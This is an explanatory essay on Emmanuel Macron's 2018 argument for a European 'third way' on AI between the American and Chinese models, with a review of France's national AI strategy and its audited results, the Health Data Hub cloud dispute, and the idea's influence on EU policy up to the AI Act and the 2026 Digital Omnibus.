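# Macron's European "third way" on AI between the United States and China

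## What Macron argued in 2018

The European "third way" on artificial intelligence is the idea that Europe should develop and govern AI by its own values rather than follow the American or Chinese model. French president Emmanuel Macron set it out in March 2018. In his account, private companies make the choices that shape AI in the United States (the market-led model), while in China a government with different values directs data collection and AI (the state-led model). He argued that Europeans wanted something else and would get it only if they took an active part in the technology.

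On 29 March 2018, less than a year after taking office, Macron announced a national AI strategy, AI for Humanity, and more than 1.5 billion euros to pay for it. In September 2017 his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had asked Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and member of parliament for Macron's party, to work out an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani and his team worked from 8 September to 8 March 2018. They heard 450 people in France and abroad, and another 1,600 took part in a public consultation, according to *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account of the day Villani presented the results. He presented them at the Collège de France, a research and teaching institution in Paris, where the speakers included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Macron announced his strategy in the closing speech. He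 also gave a long interview to the American technology magazine WIRED, and most of the argument comes from that interview.

The timing helped Macron. That same month, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to 21st Century Tech's *French President Takes AI Strategy in a Different Direction*, Macron attributed the affair to flaws in the American, market-driven way of developing AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's new privacy law, would apply from 25 May and soon became his standard example of what Europe could do instead.

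### The argument, step by step

Macron never laid the argument out as a list. In the interview he moved between driverless cars, taxes, weapons and jobs. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI forces a society to make collective choices about privacy, health, work and democracy. Macron called it "a political revolution", and he warned that it could "totally dismantle our national cohesion", a line quoted in Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018).
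2. In the United States, companies make those choices. They are "private choices that deal with collective values", as Macron put it in a passage that appears in EUobserver's *EU in race to set global artificial intelligence ethics standards* (2018).
3. In China, the data collection follows the lead of a government "whose principles and values are not ours".
4. Europeans' preferences differ from both. Macron named privacy, the balance between individual freedom and technological progress, and the integrity of human beings and their DNA.
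5. Only those who build AI get a say in its rules. A country that wants to manage its own "choice of society" has to be "an acting part of this AI revolution".
6. So Europe must build AI, and must do it at European scale.

The fifth step is stronger than Macron's own wording. "An acting part" is vague and could include regulating AI, but the rest of what he said suggests he meant building it. He told WIRED he would count it a success if France had the strongest AI "ecosystem" in Europe, in fields such as health care, transport and defence. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* quotes his promise at the Collège de France that excellent research would be "the source of our next industrial champions".

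When Macron argued for scale, he talked mainly about data and money. Euractiv's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018) quotes him as saying that, on driverless vehicles, the French strategy "must quickly become a Franco-German strategy and a European strategy". He wanted France and Germany to finance AI institutes and the next EU budget to support the ambition. The blogger Olivier Ezratty, quoted in European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*, argued that nobody leads in digital technology without a large and uniform home market. He thought France was too small and Europe too fragmented, so he saw the need for scale as a reason to doubt that Europe could achieve it.

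Macron's own example was medical records. He had decided to open French health data to researchers, in the hope of more predictive and more personal care. But the same records could go to "an insurer that will have intelligence on you and your medical risks", as he put it in a passage from ICT&Health's *Emmanuel Macron's AI Strategy* (2018). The software doesn't determine how the records are used, so somebody has to decide. If companies decide, selling the records to the insurer is an ordinary business decision. Macron did not spell out the Chinese version, but by his logic a government with less regard for individual freedom could use the records to watch people. Europe would prefer to open them for research and keep them from insurers. This needs common rules, and Macron said in the speech that opening data was "inconceivable without a European framework protecting personal data". It also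 needs European laboratories that can make use of the records, because otherwise the better care would come from foreign products designed around somebody else's idea of acceptable use.

The example clearly shows that AI raises collective choices and that different societies might settle them differently. It gives little support to the claim that only those who build AI get a say, because Europe could ban the sale of records to insurers with a law and a court even if it had no AI companies.

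Macron also argued in the interview that AI needs public consent. He said citizens would want to know what lay behind an algorithm that affected their lives, and that if a government did not deal with bias from the start, "people will eventually reject this innovation". EPIC's *French President* (2018), a notice from an American privacy group, reports his promise to open up the algorithms of the French state and of companies that take public money. For private companies without public money, he offered only "collective pressure". On this view, rules help AI gain acceptance because people will not accept the technology without them. This argument is separate from the one about sovereignty and would hold even if Europe had no rivals.

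### From AI to the whole of digital technology

On 24 May 2018, the day before GDPR took effect, Macron spoke at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, to an audience that included the heads of Microsoft and IBM. He said Europe should set global standards for tougher regulation, between a lax United States and an over-restrictive China. Dawn (2018) quoted him calling the American model "not sustainable" because it lacked "political accountability" and the Chinese one "over-centralised". He had drawn the same contrast in March, but he now used GDPR as his proof that Europe could lead.

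He went further in this direction on 12 November at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting of governments, companies and civil society. *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2018) describes "a Californian form of Internet, and a Chinese Internet". The Californian one is driven by strong private companies, which he said have "great qualities", but nobody elected them, and handing them all his decisions was "not my contract with France's citizens". In the Chinese one, he said, the state has found its place, "but it is hegemonic". He said he had great respect for the Chinese model and attributed the disagreement to different democratic preferences and a different relationship with individual freedoms.

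His proposal for a course between the two was mostly a method by which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners would write the rules together. As a first trial, Facebook would host a group of French regulators in the first half of 2019 to work out measures against hateful content. Macron mentioned AI several times but discussed investment in it and its governance only near the end. He called it "absurd" that Europe accounted for 10% of the world's investment in AI, and he renewed a proposal from the March speech for an international panel of AI experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Over eight months, his thesis about building AI had become mainly one about regulating technology. It sounded that way in Washington too, where Rosenzweig (2018), in *Is International Internet Regulation Just Ahead?*, heard "a strong vision of international internet regulation".

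The official English text of the November speech does not contain the words "third way". Macron spoke of "this new path", and the phrase "finding a way between" the two countries, which appeared in Dawn, was the reporter's. The accounts of the March speech and interview by Cassard, Euractiv, EUobserver and Axios do not quote him using the label either. The Mission Villani came close to the idea in the summary of its report, which called for Europe to invent its own specific model rather than chase a European Google. This does not prove that Macron never said "third way" in 2018, but it suggests that the label came later and from other people. By 2025 even his opponents were using it. *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), published by the Patriots for Europe Foundation, which is tied to the nationalist group in the European Parliament, contains the phrase "troisième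 voie européenne".

### Does building AI give a say in its rules?

GDPR is an obvious counterexample to the idea that only builders get a say. The law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Europe had no rival to Google or Facebook in 2018, but it had leverage because it had hundreds of millions of customers. Macron told the November forum that the regulation was "on the way to becoming a global standard". *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (Mawad, 2018) reported that even in the WIRED interview, he said the internet giants "will have to create actual legal bodies and incorporate it in Europe" and obey its rules.

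Others have since made the same case for AI itself. Barichella (2025) argues that the EU, as a "first mover" in regulating AI, is well placed to shape other countries' rules and international standards. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), written just after a global AI summit in Paris had failed to agree on common rules, argues that Europe can set the standard if it is bold enough. These are predictions, so they are weaker evidence of European influence than GDPR, which foreign companies already had to obey.

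The best reply to the objection came from inside the French government. *La guerre de l'intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle lieu ?* (Guillaume and Pajot, 2018), published in July 2018 by two analysts on the foreign ministry's planning staff, described how American companies set norms without any legislature. They sell products that so many people use that the products become the standard. Their supporters are well represented in the technical bodies that write internet standards. And in 2016 Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which the analysts saw as a way for American companies to steer the debate on ethics as well. A legislature can overrule such a standard, but it usually acts after people and businesses have adapted to the product.

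The economist Philippe Silberzahn complained in 2018 that the Villani report gave France no chance to think through the ethics of AI properly, because "we can only think by doing". On this view, a country that does not build AI will write poor rules for it, even if it has full legal power to regulate it. The argument has some force, but governments regulate medicines and aircraft they do not make, with the help of inspectors who understand them. Regulators need expertise, and a country can have considerable expertise without a national AI champion.

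Finally, a law can ban a product or attach conditions to it, but it cannot make anyone produce what Europeans would have preferred. A supplier that dislikes the conditions can stay away. Macron returned to this worry in February 2025, when he told CNN that he feared Europe would become merely a consumer of AI, without control over its direction, as reported in Slashdot's *Europe 'Not in the AI Race Today,' French President Macron Says*.

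The claim is therefore too strong as stated, but a weaker version holds. Having a large market is enough for Europe to restrict what foreign companies do. Building AI matters for things that laws address late or not at all, such as technical standards, default settings and which products exist in the first place. This gives Europe a reason to build, but it does not show that Europe must match the United States and China, or how much building would be enough.

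Some French critics accepted that those who build AI set its terms, but worried that Europe's focus on ethics and privacy would hold it back. At the conference where Villani presented the report, Antoine Petit, the head of the national research centre CNRS, warned: "Let's not become ethics specialists while the Chinese and Americans become business specialists." European Scientist asked how Europe could join the race while introducing GDPR, which limits the kind of large data collections that had put American and Chinese companies ahead. If this objection is right, the preference for privacy that gives Europe a reason to build AI also makes building it harder. Macron answered that regulation "builds the user trust that businesses need so much", and that people who trust the rules will share more data. In an interview with Berggruen and Gardels in *A Wakeup Call for Europe*, the investor Kai-Fu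 Lee also saw an opening for Europe in its concern for privacy, which he said would cause the American giants some trouble. But in 2018 Macron had no evidence yet that trust would bring in more data than the law kept out.

### Are there really two models?

Macron's contrast leaves out the role of private companies in China and of the state in the United States. China's best-known AI developers in 2018 were private companies. Guillaume and Pajot listed Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, and noted that Alibaba alone was investing 15 billion dollars over three years in a research plan with a large AI component. The Chinese state had announced a plan worth 22 billion dollars by 2020. For the United States, Guillaume and Pajot pointed to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its energy counterpart, with a combined budget of nearly 3 billion dollars, and to a federal council that had been drawing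 up an AI road map since 2016. Lee thought the two countries were alike in the most important respect, because the search for commercially useful data drove AI development in both.

Macron's description of Chinese AI companies also became less accurate during the year. In the spring he had said that a government drove the data collection of "Chinese players", which could describe private companies under state direction. In November he told the Internet Governance Forum that in the Chinese system the major players in AI "are held by the government". This was wrong as a description of ownership. Four months earlier, his own foreign ministry's analysts had more accurately described the companies as the Communist Party's allies in the private sector.

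The best defence of Macron's contrast is the close ties that Guillaume and Pajot described between the large Chinese companies and the authorities. These ties gave the companies access to vast public data. A private company in this position makes money as an American one does, but it cannot easily refuse the government. Macron was asking who has final control, which ownership does not settle, so the contrast holds up on the Chinese side if it is about political control.

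Macron's description of the United States has held up less well. In 2018 it was fair to say that companies made most of the choices about AI there. Since January 2026, however, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Elected legislators passed these laws, which addresses at least part of Macron's complaint about political accountability. A defender of his thesis can fairly reply that companies still decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, and that a few states are not the whole country. But these points describe a difference of degree between Europe and the United States, and Macron had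 presented it as a difference between two kinds of society.

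## The French programme and what it delivered

*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, the report Villani presented in March 2018, was supposed to turn Macron's argument into policy. Villani wanted a state-led European model rather than a "European Google", because he did not trust market forces to keep France politically independent. His examples of dependence were an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

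### Villani's instruments

Villani began with data. A few very large companies were getting most of the benefit from it, so he wanted to make it a "common good", a resource whose use and governance a community decides. Companies would pool their data with the state as a trusted third party, presumably because firms have little reason to hand data to a competitor. In some cases the state could force them to open data of public interest. Small companies, public laboratories and government departments could then build systems that had been out of their reach.

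He advised France to concentrate on health, ecology, transport, and defence and security. He thought these four sectors served the public interest, needed the state's involvement and might give France and Europe an advantage. Each sector would get a shared platform offering data, software and computing power. It would also get a "sandbox", which would temporarily relax some rules so that developers could test products in the field.

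Public procurement would provide some of the customers. French public bodies spent close to 70 billion euros a year on purchases, and Villani thought too little of this went to innovation. He wanted them to use the money to support European industry.

He proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes. Private companies, many of them foreign, were hiring researchers away from public laboratories every week. The institutes would keep researchers in France with less paperwork and large salary supplements, and would connect them with companies that could use their results. He also wanted to at least double early-career pay in public research and to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years.

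Finally, Villani wanted algorithms that people could understand and check. The state would fund research into explaining how AI systems reach their results. Certified public experts would audit algorithms and databases when a court case, a regulator or the Defender of Rights (the French ombudsman) required it. This was meant to expose bias and discrimination that a system's users could not see.

Most of these instruments depended on one another. A data platform is of little use without researchers, and a start-up that comes out of an institute still needs customers.

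### What Macron adopted and what it cost

The strategy that Macron announced on 29 March 2018 had four strands: research and higher education, open data, support for the priority sectors, and an ethical framework. It was close to Villani's plan, but the programme that followed was much narrower. The best evidence is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an evaluation by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court. The auditors found that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, dealt mostly with research and left out most of the rest. In 2025, about a third of Villani's recommendations had still largely not been carried out.

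The 1.5 billion euros was state money only. According to the audit, the state planned to spend 1,527 million euros and eventually committed 1,272 million. Officials also announced varying amounts of private funding, but the auditors could not establish a reliable figure for the private contribution.

| Area, 2018–2022 | Planned (million euros) | Committed (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
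| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

These figures are approximate because the government drew the money mainly from existing programmes, so that it could start quickly, and the ministries then struggled greatly to work out what they had spent on AI. The armed forces ministry also ran the defence part separately. Excluding defence, the state committed about 900 million euros over five years, or roughly 180 million a year. Research received more than planned, while the economic part received less than a third of its intended budget.

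### The institutes and their researchers

In April 2019, an international jury chose four "3IA" institutes in Paris, Grenoble and Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Together they have 150 research chairs. Inria, the national computer science institute, estimates that in four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. They also signed over a hundred partnerships with companies.

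In an earlier evaluation in April 2023, the Cour des comptes had concluded that prioritising research kept France from falling behind. This is plausible but hard to test, since French mathematics and computer science were already strong in 2018. The auditors also found weaknesses in how the state had set up the institutes, which did not really start work until 2021, three years after Macron's speech. The jury gave more weight to individual projects than to the strength of the institutions behind them, which may be why it passed over Paris-Saclay, a major research university. The auditors also considered the four-year funding periods too short.

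The evidence on keeping researchers is mixed. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-most in the world. But only 8% of the institutes' chairs are international, and the "Choose France" scheme to attract researchers from abroad fell short of its ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. In 2025, seven years after Villani had asked for starting salaries to double, the auditors still described private-sector pay as a real challenge for academic careers. The total number of researchers doesn't measure how many left, so it cannot show whether the programme slowed the departures that worried Villani.

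Good research did not reliably lead to products either. The BigScience project developed Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. According to the auditors, Bloom never led to a product comparable to ChatGPT because nobody brought together a group of companies and enough funding to support it.

### Weaker results elsewhere

The programme did much less to get companies and public bodies to use AI. In a series of "AI Challenges", start-ups developed systems for large companies and government departments in Villani's priority sectors. These sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust enough for the job.

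The auditors found that the state had made very little use of its purchasing power to spread AI in public services. Its digital directorate preferred to develop its own tools, even when French software companies might have offered better ones. From 2023 the strategy contained no money for AI in public services. In another report, from October 2025, the Cour des comptes found that France was struggling to meet its ambitions for digital sovereignty, a finding the chairman of an Assemblée nationale inquiry later raised with its auditors.

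France made some progress towards AI that people can check. Confiance.ai, a project on reliable AI for industry, released more than a hundred software components. In January 2025 the government announced an institute to evaluate the safety of AI models, with a planned budget of 36 million euros, but it had committed none of that money by the end of June. These technical projects are useful, but they fall short of the corps of public auditors that Villani proposed for court cases and discrimination complaints.

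### The later phases

The government announced a second phase in November 2021, with 1.5 billion euros of state money. Budget cuts reduced this to 1.055 billion. The main aim was to spread AI through the economy, yet only 10 million euros, about 1%, went to helping companies adopt it. Two thirds went to research and higher education. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed 830 million euros and paid out 289 million.

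The largest item was a network of nine "AI Clusters", which absorbed the four 3IA institutes. The state cut the clusters' funding from 450 to 360 million euros and their term from seven years to five, and it first committed money three years after the announcement. Private companies contributed more than expected, including some of the kind Villani had wanted France to depend on less. Facebook's French subsidiary and its parent Meta co-finance two clusters in Paris, and the Chinese company Huawei co-finances the one in Grenoble. The state still pays more than the companies do in all three, so this hardly amounts to foreign control, but France's independence in AI research depends partly on foreign money.

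ChatGPT surprised the planners. They had consulted scientists widely, but the research programme they designed from late 2021 did not prioritise generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The government redirected some of the money in 2023. France had one company working on such models at the start of that year and about ten soon afterwards, though public money was only one of several reasons for the increase.

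Official verdicts on the strategy differ. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a November report for the French parliament's technology office, judged French AI policy "en demi-teinte", or mixed, and its start slow. A year later the auditors were more positive, placing France among Europe's leaders and noting its rise from 13th to 5th place in the Global AI Index. They also said that France could compare itself with its competitors only if the United States and China, the two countries Macron had measured Europe against, were left out.

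In February 2025, the French government claimed in *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) that more than 2.5 billion euros had been invested in research and technology since 2018. The commitments in the audit total about 2.1 billion euros by mid-2025, and that money has not necessarily been spent. AI projects under other programmes may explain part of the gap.

A third phase began in February 2025, again without a thorough evaluation of the previous ones. The auditors thought the sums announced for it were far below those of the first two phases. The member of parliament Antoine Valentin said in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the AI minister, that the government added 655 million euros in June 2026. He also complained that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant from July 2025 to March 2026.

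### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub is the closest thing France built to one of Villani's sector platforms. A law of July 2019 created it to bring together the health data of patients treated in France and give researchers simpler, secure access, including for work on AI. It received about 80 million euros of the first-phase money. The most important data are in the national health data system, whose main database contains the public health insurer's reimbursement records.

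The Hub chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to host the platform. A document it published later (Health Data Hub, 2024) shows that it finished comparing possible hosts in February 2019, on security, functions, performance, cost and speed. It held no call for tenders. In a question to the health minister, the member of parliament Philippe Juvin recalled the justification that only Microsoft had the technical capacity. In March 2021 the anti-corruption group Anticor took the case to the national financial prosecutor, alleging favouritism.

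That complaint would have applied to a French supplier too, but the sovereignty objection was specific to an American one. Microsoft has to obey American law, so American authorities might demand French patients' data even if it was stored in Europe. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the EU and that nobody could completely rule out a request from American intelligence services. It therefore required special precautions under the supervision of the Cnil, the French data protection authority.

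The government answered that it was hard to find a European host that performed well enough. At the end of 2020 it promised to move the platform to one within two years, but missed that deadline. In January 2022 it gave up asking the Cnil for permission to hold a copy of the main national databases because it expected a refusal. Researchers still had to wait for the health insurer to extract the data, and approval and extraction together could take more than six months. Clara Chappaz, as minister for AI, later admitted in the Assemblée nationale that the national data were not in the Hub because it had no sufficiently secure host.

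The auditors thought the state had become fixated in this dispute on where the data were stored, without weighing the real risks against the benefits for public health and the economy. Nor had it made comparisons with other equally sensitive data already on foreign clouds. This is a serious objection, since slow access to data also harms patients. But the choice of Microsoft had helped cause the delay, because the government did not expect the Cnil to accept Microsoft as host for the Hub's full database.

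The Cnil did accept Microsoft's Azure as a host for health insurance data in December 2023, according to Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a member of parliament who objected that French companies such as OVH and Scaleway could do the job. A 2024 law then tightened the requirements. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* explains that sensitive data must now be held by cloud providers that can protect it from access under foreign law. The government launched a new selection process in July 2025 and hoped to have the new host running by summer 2026.

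On 23 April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is called in French, announced that it had chosen Scaleway. The Hub's director, Hela Ghariani, explained the decision under oath six days later, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026). Eight cloud providers had made offers, but none met all of the more than 350 technical requirements. The Hub went ahead because it could work around what was missing. Ghariani said that French and European providers had improved a lot since 2023, for example in encryption and access control.

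Her account supports the government's claim that European clouds had not been good enough earlier. It also shows that the Hub could manage with a host that did not meet every requirement. The gaps may have been too wide in 2019, but nobody found out because there was no call for tenders. The Hub now expects its demands to help improve what European providers offer, which is roughly what Villani had wanted public procurement to do. If it had chosen a European company in 2019, this might have started seven years earlier, but the platform might have been slower or less secure in the meantime.

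In May 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé expected to start hosting the main national database on Scaleway at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027, which requires the Cnil's permission. More than 250 projects were still on Azure in April, and Ghariani planned to keep that platform running for another 12 to 18 months. Moving to Scaleway should make it faster to prepare data for researchers, but each project will still need to go through an ethics committee and the Cnil.

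When the Hub chose Scaleway, the company had the certificate that French law requires for hosting health data. But Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* reports that the company was still working towards SecNumCloud, the French security label that certifies protection from laws such as the American CLOUD Act.

Hospitals have a similar problem. The state has put 75 million euros into data warehouses where hospitals can store patient records for research. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Cour des comptes acknowledged progress but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete. The rules do not always require the most secure kind of sovereign hosting for this data.

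## How the idea entered European and international rules

On 25 April 2018, four weeks after Macron's speech, the European Commission published a strategy for Europe to lead in AI "in its own way and based on its values". Agence Europe's report *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* opened with "After France". Much of the work had started before Macron spoke, although the timing suggests that Brussels took the idea from Paris.

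### What Brussels had already begun

The EU had funded AI research since 2004, mostly in robotics. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018) lists the political steps that followed. In May 2017 the Commission reviewed its digital strategy and stressed that Europe should have a leading position in AI. The European Parliament made recommendations on civil law rules for robots. In October 2017 the European Council, where heads of government meet, invited the Commission to propose "a European approach to artificial intelligence" and asked for high standards of data protection and ethics. The Commission had also emphasised AI in its September 2017 industrial policy, as governments recalled in the Council of the EU's *Projet de conclusions du Conseil sur le plan coordonné* (2019).

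Five months before Macron's speech, governments had already asked for a European AI policy with European ethical standards, so the request cannot have come from the speech or from the Villani report. French views may still have shaped it, since Macron sat in the European Council and his prime minister had appointed Villani the month before the request.

### The three texts of 2018

On 10 April 2018, twelve days after the speech, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. It refers to the European Council's request of October 2017 but not to the French strategy. One clause closely resembles Macron's argument that only those who build AI get a say in its rules. In it, the governments described industrial capacity and its use, including better access to public data, as "essential conditions to influence AI development". Twenty-five governments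 are unlikely to have rewritten a joint text in twelve days, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence or reflects an idea already common among European governments.

The Commission's strategy cites France, mentioning the 1.5 billion euros and a national strategy "building on the Villani report". It also cites Germany, which had set up a platform on learning systems and produced a report on the ethics of automated driving, and Finland, which had its own strategy. The Commission planned several measures that Villani had asked for, including a network of research centres, regulatory sandboxes, research into explainable AI and joint public procurement, but most of these extended existing EU programmes. It warned that Europe might become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* described the strategy's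 contents before it was published.

The Commission's strategy left out Villani's more interventionist proposals. It called on companies to recognise the value of sharing their data and offered them guidance, for example, but did not propose forcing them to open it. In a January 2019 report for the French Senate, *La stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019) pointed to another gap. Villani had raised the question of keeping European data in the EU and limiting access for companies without a clear European base, and the senators thought the EU might have to be firmer about this. They also regretted that Europe had no real industrial policy, and wanted governments to subsidise AI jointly under an exception to the EU's state aid rules, as governments had just done for microelectronics. The senators were still asking for these measures nine months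 after the strategy, which suggests that Paris did not dictate it.

The third text is the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 December 2018. The Commission and the member states had worked on it since June. It traces AI's place on the Council's agenda to a summit that Estonia organised in September 2017. The plan encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019 and state how much it would invest. France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany already had strategies. Gattolin and colleagues put the German budget at 3 billion euros up to 2025, twice the French sum, though over a longer period.

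The plan also set the goal of "strategic autonomy in AI". French governments had long used this term for defence, so French influence is easier to believe here. The goal still had little money behind it, and several experts told the senators that the EU would spread its funds too thinly by trying to satisfy every country.

### From guidelines to law

French influence is easier to trace through people than through citations. The 52 experts the Commission had appointed to draft ethics guidelines included several French specialists. Nozha Boujemaa of Inria, who led one of the working groups, told the senators that she wanted values that engineers could build into a system, and that developers should make their systems traceable so that others could check them afterwards. Villani had made a similar case for audits.

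In April 2019 the experts published the final guidelines, which set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. Companies were free to ignore them. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained that it had dropped the "red lines" he had worked on, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He called the result "ethics washing".

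French politicians who supported a European model also disagreed about whether its ethics would help or hinder Europe. In the Senate committee's debate, Jean Bizet called Europe's ethical lead an asset, while André Reichardt thought it might be a handicap against China. Joëlle Garriaud-Maylam said Europeans were sometimes naive and suffered from rules they had imposed on themselves. Benoît Huré answered that being right too early was not always a handicap. Gattolin, who co-wrote the report, reassured his colleagues that the EU had chosen ethical "lines" instead of ethical rules.

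As a candidate for European Commission president in July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a white paper in February 2020, which proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses. Germany contributed more to this approach than France did. In October 2019, its Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from no special rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The European Commission cited this proposal in the white paper, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme.

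Thierry Breton, whom Macron had nominated to the European Commission, was responsible for the single market. Still, in October 2020 the French government joined Denmark and twelve other countries in a paper that asked the Commission to rely on voluntary measures where it could and to keep the high-risk category narrow. France was already cautious about regulating AI three years before its dispute over general-purpose models.

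The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. For high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, it requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. It requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines and does not regulate most other AI. Each member state must also offer a regulatory sandbox.

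One entry on the high-risk list, AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, closely matches Macron's example of the insurer and the medical records. The law lets insurers use such systems under conditions, which is less strict than he seemed to want. There is no sign that the entry came from him.

### The panel that became a partnership

Macron proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which regularly assesses the evidence on climate change for governments. Canada joined the project in 2018. In December, the European Commission noted only that "some Member States" had proposed such a process.

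The purpose had already shifted by then. The mandate that Gattolin and colleagues quoted was to "support and guide" the responsible adoption of AI, with attention to human rights but also to innovation and economic growth. The IPCC has no mandate to promote anything. A body that encourages the use of AI is in a weaker position to warn governments that some AI is dangerous.

The United States resisted the plan in 2019 because it feared that the new body would slow innovation. It joined in 2020, after American officials came to see the project as a way for democracies to work together against China's influence. The Global Partnership on AI started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, a secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and expert centres in Paris and Montreal. Macron had presented Europe's path as separate from both great powers, but the main institution to come out of his proposal included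 the United States and not China.

The partnership's experts wrote reports and ran projects on responsible AI, data governance, innovation and the future of work, but they never produced a regular assessment with the standing of the IPCC's. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership into the OECD's work on AI and kept its name.

Others took up Macron's original idea. The British government organised an international report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment. The panel comes closest to what Macron had proposed seven years earlier, and its member states include China.

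### France against duties for general-purpose models

The Commission had designed the AI Act around particular uses, an approach that didn't suit general-purpose models because each can have thousands of uses. In May 2022, France chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. That month, France circulated a draft that would have applied many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. ChatGPT came out that November. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

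By then France had a developer to protect, Mistral, which three French researchers had founded that spring. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. In June 2023, he and more than 150 business leaders signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's version of the law would drive companies out of Europe. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products, not the models they are built on.

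In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and negotiations with the European Parliament stalled. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a "model card" describing what a model could do, its limits and how they had tested it. A European body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but governments might add them later if companies kept breaking their codes.

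The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. This makes some sense for a small developer that cannot foresee every use of its model. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model often cannot examine the training data or test for hidden faults. If only the toolmaker has legal duties, it must answer for defects it did not cause and cannot repair. Many of these toolmakers are European, while most large model developers are American, so the proposal could have moved costs from American companies to European ones.

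It is hard to establish how much Mistral influenced the French position. Breton said publicly that the company was defending its business, not the general interest. Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, and its government was worried about industrial competitiveness. Italy had no comparable company but took the same side, so lobbying by Mistral cannot be the whole explanation.

The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training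 took more than 10^25 computing operations. None of the models Mistral had released by then came near that figure. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. This preserved part of the three governments' idea, but the duties themselves are binding, and companies that breach them can be fined.

Macron attacked the deal two days later in Toulouse. He said Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". France held out until the governments approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested 15 million euros in the company. The partnership infuriated members of the European Parliament who had heard for months that the rules would hurt Europe's independence from American companies. The investment was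 small and gave Microsoft no control, but it made that argument look weaker.

### The Digital Omnibus

At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The next day the European Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the EU's digital laws. Other governments and many companies, including Mistral, had also called for a pause, so the proposal cannot be attributed to France alone.

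The part on AI is now law. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council then approved it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to a statement on the EU diplomatic service's page *Artificial Intelligence*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says it took effect on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

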